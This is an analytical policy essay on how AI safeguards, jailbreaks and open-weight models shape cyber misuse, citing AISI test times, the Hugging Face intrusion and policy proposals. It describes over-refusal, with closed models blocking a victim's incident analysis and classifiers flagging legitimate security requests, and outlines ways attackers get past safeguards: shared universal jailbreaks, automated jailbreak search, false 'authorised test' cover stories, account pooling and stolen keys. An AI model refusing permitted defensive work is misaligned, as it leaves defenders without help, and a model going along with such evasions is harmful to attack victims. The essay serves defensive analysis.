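Each time a closed model gains a new ability, defenders get another buffer before open-weight models catch up. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with that ability would appear between January and April 2027. The gap could easily change, but defenders may have only a few months, so Uren's advice to concentrate on securing systems is sound even if the safeguards work.

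The buffer lasts only as long as attackers can't use the ability through the closed model itself. If, a month after release, someone finds a jailbreak that unlocks Astra's hacking skills and OpenAI doesn't fix it, the buffer lasts one month for people who have that jailbreak. Its length therefore depends on how hard such jailbreaks are to find.

### Hours of expert work

When AISI published its trends report, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But the effort required had changed. On one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that worked for biological misuse. On another, released six months later, this took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

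The 40-fold figure compares two systems in biology, one of the best-defended subjects, so it doesn't show an industry-wide trend. AISI found jailbreaks much more easily in other subjects. In later tests of hacking safeguards, it also found them within hours or days.

| System | Type of misuse | What AISI's testers achieved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system in the trends report | Biological | Universal jailbreak, from a known weakness | 10 minutes |
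| Second system, six months newer | Biological | New universal jailbreak | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | Universal jailbreak, including for work over many steps | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Universal jailbreaks in every round of testing | Often within hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hacking | Jailbreak for single questions | A few hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hacking | Harmful actions over several steps, but no complete long task | About two days |

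The Decoder reported the GPT-5.5 time, and SC Media reported the Fable 5 results. SC Media also quotes AISI's warning that the times don't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models. AISI had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the testers of GPT-5.6 could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of its policy, and watch in real time whether a classifier had flagged them. An outsider would have to guess at all this and might be banned while guessing. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

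Attackers also have advantages. There are more of them, and they can work for months. They can automate the search for jailbreaks with a method such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI introduced in February 2026. The method uses computing time instead of hours of expert work, so how hard an attack is depends mostly on whether the provider notices the queries.

Attackers can also share a jailbreak. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and a thousand people use it, each user's share of the work is about 25 seconds. The seven hours become a serious obstacle only if the provider fixes jailbreaks quickly. Attackers have to spend seven hours a month finding new jailbreaks if each fix takes a month, but seven hours a day if each fix takes a day.

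OpenAI's own tests show that improving safeguards can stop a known jailbreak. The company used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI improved them. The jailbreak itself barely reduced the model's ability, so the drop came from the external safeguards. The 0% result applies only to that jailbreak and doesn't predict how well the safeguards would block the next one.

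There is also some evidence that old jailbreaks stop working on newer models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks already known to the security company 0DIN worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last number is a minimum because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. This is a steep decline over two releases for someone who tries old jailbreaks on each new model, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to make a new one.

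OpenAI argues that jailbreaks are especially hard to use for hacking, because an attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. It says the effort required rises exponentially if every exchange needs its own jailbreak. That is true if a single failure ends the attack. With a 90% chance of success at each of 50 exchanges, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if the attacker can try again after a block, 50 successes take only about 56 attempts on average. The argument therefore depends on the provider closing accounts after repeated blocks. It also doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak that works at every step, which is why OpenAI concentrates on blocking those.

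### What a ban can teach the company

A company has to notice someone before it can ban them, and the records it collects are useful even if the person returns the next day. OpenAI escalates accounts that reach a set level of risk for closer automated review and sometimes for review by staff. It may then restrict or close the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of Fable 5 for 30 days, which lets it study a jailbreak it missed at the time. It says the policy has hurt it with customers.

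These records also help people outside the company, as OpenAI's records did in the knaithe case and in Anthropic's Kenyan investigation. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports before publishing them.

Suppose, in the invented example, that the records of the 20 attackers who got through let the company warn victims in time to stop three of their 12 otherwise successful attacks. That averts another 5% of the original harm, so when *r* is 1, the share averted rises from 10% to 15%. Better open-weight models don't reduce this benefit unless those 20 attackers also switch to them.

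A refusal that sends an attacker to a private copy of GLM-5.2 may prevent the next attack, but it may also end the company's only record of what the attacker was planning. The company could learn more by letting a suspect continue under observation, but it would then be helping to commit the crime. In practice, the records cover what happened before the ban, and their value depends on how quickly somebody acts on them.

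### When the safeguards stop the defenders

Attackers and defenders often ask for the same things, so a stricter safeguard blocks more requests from both. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests about security, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95 of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will also block 198 legitimate requests, which is about two-thirds of everything it blocks.

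Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones did, and it lets users retry on a less capable model. These blocks are a nuisance for most people, but in July 2026 they became a serious problem for a company under attack.

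Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which runs a library of AI models, responded after AI agents broke in and took internal data and credentials. The company wanted to use AI to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading closed models through their commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, reconstructed the sequence of events, and found which credentials the intruders had touched. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days.

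In a later report, the company named the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work" (Fortune, 2026). The weaker model, Opus, was no help as a backup because it refused too.

The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own models, as OpenAI announced on 21 July (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Willison (2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its guardrails turned off, and calls the incident the strongest example yet of unequal access to models making software harder to secure. It is a good example because the attacking models had no safeguards while the defenders' models had strict ones. It doesn't show whether criminals switch to open-weight models when they are blocked, since nobody had blocked these attackers.

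Wei (2026) concludes in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models aren't inherently safer. The headline overstates GLM-5.2's role, because the model analysed an intrusion that Hugging Face's own monitoring had already detected. The American models were also capable of the analysis, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. A provider can solve that problem for customers it has checked in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some security teams. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack, which also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

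The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that its author's team recently had a similar experience with closed models. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens or how much damage it causes, so it is hard to weigh against the harm that safeguards prevent.

In the invented example, any harm refusals do to defenders would matter most when *r* is 1. The safeguards then prevent only six of 60 successful attacks, so they would do more harm than good if refusals hampered defenders enough to let seven other attacks succeed. When *r* is 1/6, the safeguards prevent 41 attacks, and refusals would have to let 41 others succeed to cancel that out.

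Defenders can switch models too, as Hugging Face did. If open-weight models are good enough and cheap enough to make safeguards pointless against attackers, they should also spare defenders most of the harm from refusals. But an attacker chooses when to start and can set up a model beforehand, while a company may discover only after the intruder is inside that its usual model won't help. A small firm with no suitable servers would then have to rent them or send its stolen credentials to an outside service.

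## What can developers, hosting companies and governments do?

AI companies can make a jailbreak harder to reuse by warning one another about it, so that other services can block it before attackers try it there. These warnings don't change a model that someone has already downloaded. To make open-weight models less useful as a fallback, developers have to act before they publish the weights, hosting companies have to police their customers, and possible victims have to fix their systems before attackers reach them.

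### Warning other companies

The main formal arrangement for sharing jailbreaks is a voluntary agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. All its members signed the agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers information about jailbreaks and other flaws, suspected attackers and the technical traces they leave, and dangerous new capabilities. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

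With such an agreement, only one company has to notice a jailbreak. Suppose that a jailbreak works on three companies' services, each company takes 30 days on average to notice it, and a fix takes two days. If the companies work alone, each service stays vulnerable for 32 days on average. If the first to notice tells the others at once, the average falls to 12 days, assuming each company has the same chance of noticing every day, independently of the others.

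The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that the Forum's members have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks. The Forum credits the exchange with helping them improve their safeguards, but it did not say how many jailbreaks were shared or fixed, or give an example of a warning that stopped an attacker. It has good reason to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but publishing a count, or the usual time to a fix, would give attackers little help and would let outsiders judge whether the exchange works.

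The best-documented use of the agreement protects the companies' own business. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors distilling their models. The companies may not share information as readily about fraudsters who do not cost them money.

None of the Chinese companies that publish the leading open-weight models belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so DeepSeek may not recognise an attacker on its hosted service even if all six Forum members would. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In a May 2026 brief, it also called for clearer legal frameworks and protections for companies that share information (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

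Technical traces can go out of date quickly. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt any program that was detected until nothing flagged it. A list of that group's files would soon have been useless. Payment details and working habits are harder to replace, but companies may be more reluctant to share them because they identify customers who might turn out to be innocent.

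### Retesting after a disclosure

A company that hears about a competitor's jailbreak has to test its own models with new prompts that use the same method, as well as with the reported text. Xu and colleagues found that an attack method can work on a new model even when its existing prompts usually fail there, so a company that tried only those prompts might wrongly decide it was safe. The testers should also send the same requests without the jailbreak, to see whether it makes any difference, and repeat each prompt several times because answers vary.

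In June, Anthropic ran a retest of this kind and found that other companies' models could identify the software flaws in Amazon's report without a jailbreak. Outside organizations can also prompt retests, as the CERT Coordination Center did with its 2025 notice to several companies. But if the vulnerable model has open weights, the developer can fix only its own hosted service and its next release.

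Retesting also does little against the cover stories that real attackers use. A false claim to be an authorised tester has no fixed wording to block, and thousands of people make the same claim honestly. Checking who the customer is would work better. OpenAI and Anthropic already vet some security teams. If every company reserved its riskiest help for vetted customers, the false claim would fail everywhere, however the attacker worded it. Attackers would then have more reason to steal a vetted customer's access key.

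### Finding pooled accounts

Account pooling lets an attacker keep trying a jailbreak, because they can lose one account and continue with the next. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes operators who fund large-scale misuse partly by abusing free trials. Closing five accounts a day achieves little if an operator can open ten. A company does better to look for what the accounts have in common, such as a payment card, a device or long passages of identical text, and close them all at once.

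Google disables malicious accounts on Gemini, but a pool like the one that combined Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts can keep running on the accounts that remain. Each company sees only its own part of the pool, so sharing information between companies should help most against such pools.

Stolen keys are harder to detect, because the attacker's requests are mixed with a real customer's. Customers can help by setting a spending limit and replacing their keys regularly. One attacker in Anthropic's report used a victim's key for roughly three weeks, and replacing keys weekly would have ended that access sooner. Companies also have to avoid banning universities and businesses that send many people's requests through one account.

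Closing a pool may push some of its users towards open-weight models. That would still reduce harm if those models are worse at the tasks those users want done, but it makes the measures against fallback more important.

### Taking the hacking out of Kimi

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it was unusually open about trying to make an open-weight model less useful to hackers. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming exercises.

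Moonshot then measured the effect by having the model attack recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

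The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The effect on a single attempt may be somewhat larger. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the model would succeed on about 54% of attempts before the cuts and 43% after, a difference that would matter little to an attacker who can easily retry.

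The effect was small partly because Moonshot started late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it began with whatever hacking ability K3 already had. Writing an exploit also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep because customers pay for it.

Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. An attacker who cared about the lower score could download DeepSeek's model instead, so one developer's cuts achieve little unless other developers make them too.

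Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that push hacking ability beyond what already exists. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard loosens every time a closed model improves. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to selected organisations in June. About five months later, anyone could download a model with a similar ability to attack networks, even after Moonshot's cuts.

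Filtering should work better in biology, where a developer can remove specialist knowledge that most users never need. DeepSeek R1 has such knowledge. It scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6%, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

*Deep Ignorance* filtered such material out of the training data from the start, in models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and their other abilities did not suffer. This protection is much stronger than refusal training. But the models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might look up some of what the filter had removed. The models were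 also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed.

### Weights that resist retraining

An attacker can retrain a downloaded model to undo its safeguards. For GLM-5.3, this costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026). Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make weights harder to retrain.

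In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published one method, called TAR, that simulates an attacker during training. It retrains a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how much of the dangerous ability returns, and adjusts the original weights so that less returns next time. In their tests, the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that modest changes to the attack could defeat TAR and a similar method. Defenders have to anticipate every way of retraining the model, because an attacker needs only one that works.

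*Deep Ignorance* found that models trained on filtered data resisted tampering more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. For now, leaving knowledge out of the training data is more likely to work than trying to block access to it later, at least for subjects a developer can omit without making the model much less useful.

Tamper-resistant refusals also wouldn't stop many of the hackers in the public record, who didn't need to retrain a model to get past its refusals. The Cairn group, for example, told GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 that its attacks were authorised tests, and the models complied without any retraining.

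### Safeguards at the host

Anyone without a data-centre server has to run GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 on someone else's server. The server's owner can add back the filters, monitoring and bans that are lost when a model's weights are published. A host can limit reuse by blocking a known jailbreak on every open-weight model it offers, and limit fallback by banning people who come to it after another company has banned them, if it learns of the earlier ban.

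In the known cases, the attackers' activity left signs that hosts could detect. EvilTokens sent thousands of stolen emails per victim through the hosting company Groq, with the same false job title in every session. PROMPTSTEAL sent its requests through Hugging Face. Outside researchers described the abuse publicly in both cases. The hosts may have acted without announcing it, but nobody has published figures on how many attackers hosting companies catch, so we can't tell how well these safeguards work in practice.

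Developers could set a minimum standard in their licences. TechInformed reports that some businesses selling access to Kimi K3 must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Moonshot could use that agreement to require abuse monitoring. The requirement would not affect companies that run the model only for themselves, because the licence exempts them, or criminal hosts that ignore the licence.

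Cloud companies that rent out bare servers see less evidence of misuse, because they don't normally read prompts and their customers expect them not to. They can check a customer's identity before renting out eight or more data-centre chips, and respond quickly to complaints. Model libraries can remove versions of models altered to never refuse. This would inconvenience novices who want a ready-made version, but people would share copies elsewhere.

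All of these measures work only on the host's own network, so they don't stop a fraudster from running a small Llama model at home or an attacker from looking for a less careful host. They are most useful against hackers who want the largest models, because those hackers have the fewest other places to run them.

### Testing before the weights are public

Governments can test an open-weight model before its developer publishes the weights. Moonshot opened its hosted service for Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment between those dates. Testers can learn a lot in eleven days, but their results make the model less useful to attackers as a fallback only if the developer is willing to delay the release or change the model. Neither the UK nor the US government could order Moonshot to do either.

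The Center for a New American Security proposes that the US Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release, covering how easily the model can be jailbroken. It also wants America's cybersecurity agency to issue alerts and companies to share information about AI threats through a new centre. An assessment published after the weights are released can't keep them from attackers, but 72 hours is soon enough to be useful to defenders, who can learn from it which attacks have just become easier.

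China's government has more power over these releases than any other, because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. In October it proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that find software flaws automatically, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which cites Reuters. Applying such rules to the weights of general-purpose models could slow the supply of new open-weight models to attackers, but copies already in circulation would remain.

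### What the House chairs proposed

In November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the report's title as "Beijing's AI Playbook". The chairs compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace.

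*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations, most of which concern lawful customers and suppliers. The table sorts the main proposals by whom they would affect.

| Proposal | Who would have to change | Likely effect on attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Contractors and infrastructure operators | None on their choice of model |
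| Create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product | Software suppliers | None on their choice of model |
| Build a competitive American open-weight model | American developers | One more model to download |
| Evaluate Chinese models systematically | Government agencies | Indirect, by warning defenders |
| Impose costs on unauthorised distillation | Mainly Chinese developers | Open-weight models might improve more slowly |
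| Share threat information and strengthen defences | Agencies and companies | More attacks fail |

The chairs want the bans mainly to prevent dependence on China and hidden flaws in American products, so it would be unfair to judge them only as measures against misuse. But the chairs also cite attackers' use of the models. Their foreword describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. A ban on Chinese models in American federal contracts would not have affected that attacker.

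The burden would fall on companies that obey the law. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But an attacker using an agent framework can often switch models by changing a setting.

The proposal on distillation could affect attackers, though the evidence is thin. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's weak results at writing exploits fit the accusation. Fable's safeguards would have kept most exploits out of the answers that K3 learned from. If Moonshot did train K3 this way, safeguards on closed models also limit what attackers can later download. That limit may not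 last. K3.1 Pro, released just over three months after K3, scored 81% on Moonshot's own test, against K3's 33%, and Moonshot credits the new model's gains to much more reinforcement learning.

### What open weights are good for

Any limit on open-weight models also burdens lawful users, who far outnumber attackers. AISI warns about the models' risks but also lists their benefits: organisations can run them privately, adapt them to particular tasks and pay only for the computing.

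Airbnb, for example, runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing and doesn't have to send its customers' messages to China. The House committees accept that hosting the models in America substantially reduces the risk of data reaching China.

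Price also matters. The think tank's report found Chinese models selling for up to 17 times less than comparable American ones. Independence matters as well, because a developer can't change or withdraw a model that users have downloaded. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June because of a government order.

Researchers need the weights as well. Angell, Gupta, Schaeffer and their colleagues needed to look inside dozens of models and retrain them to study why jailbreaks transfer, and AISI says some of its safety research also requires weights. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during a break-in supports this argument.

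These are strong arguments for having good open-weight models, but weaker ones for publishing the most dangerous abilities immediately. Waiting a few months between launching the hosted service and publishing the weights would preserve most of the benefits and give defenders more time. Airbnb's assistant doesn't need to be able to write attacks on the Linux kernel, and most researchers could do their work on a model that is a few months old. Security teams would lose something from the delay, but developers can give them early access, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. However, developers compete to release first, and the gaps for GLM-5.3 and the Kimi models lasted only weeks.

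### Faster defence

Fixing a software flaw protects against everyone who would have used it, whichever AI model they have. For example, a criminal group found a flaw in an administration tool with the help of an AI model other than Gemini. The flaw let an intruder with a stolen password skip the second login check. Google had no account to ban, so it told the tool's maker about the flaw, and thinks this may have prevented a mass attack.

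AI can help to find and fix flaws at the speed this requires. Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to look for them and another, CodeMender, to fix them. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urge organisations to use the months before open-weight models catch up to get basic security right and adopt AI-assisted defences. Open-weight models have already caught up with the abilities of Claude Mythos 5.

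A patch also protects only those who install it, and many break-ins don't depend on a software flaw. In one extortion case in Anthropic's September report, the attackers used one stolen developer credential to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. No patch would have stopped them, but limiting each credential to the access its owner needs might have, as might responding to an alarm within an hour.
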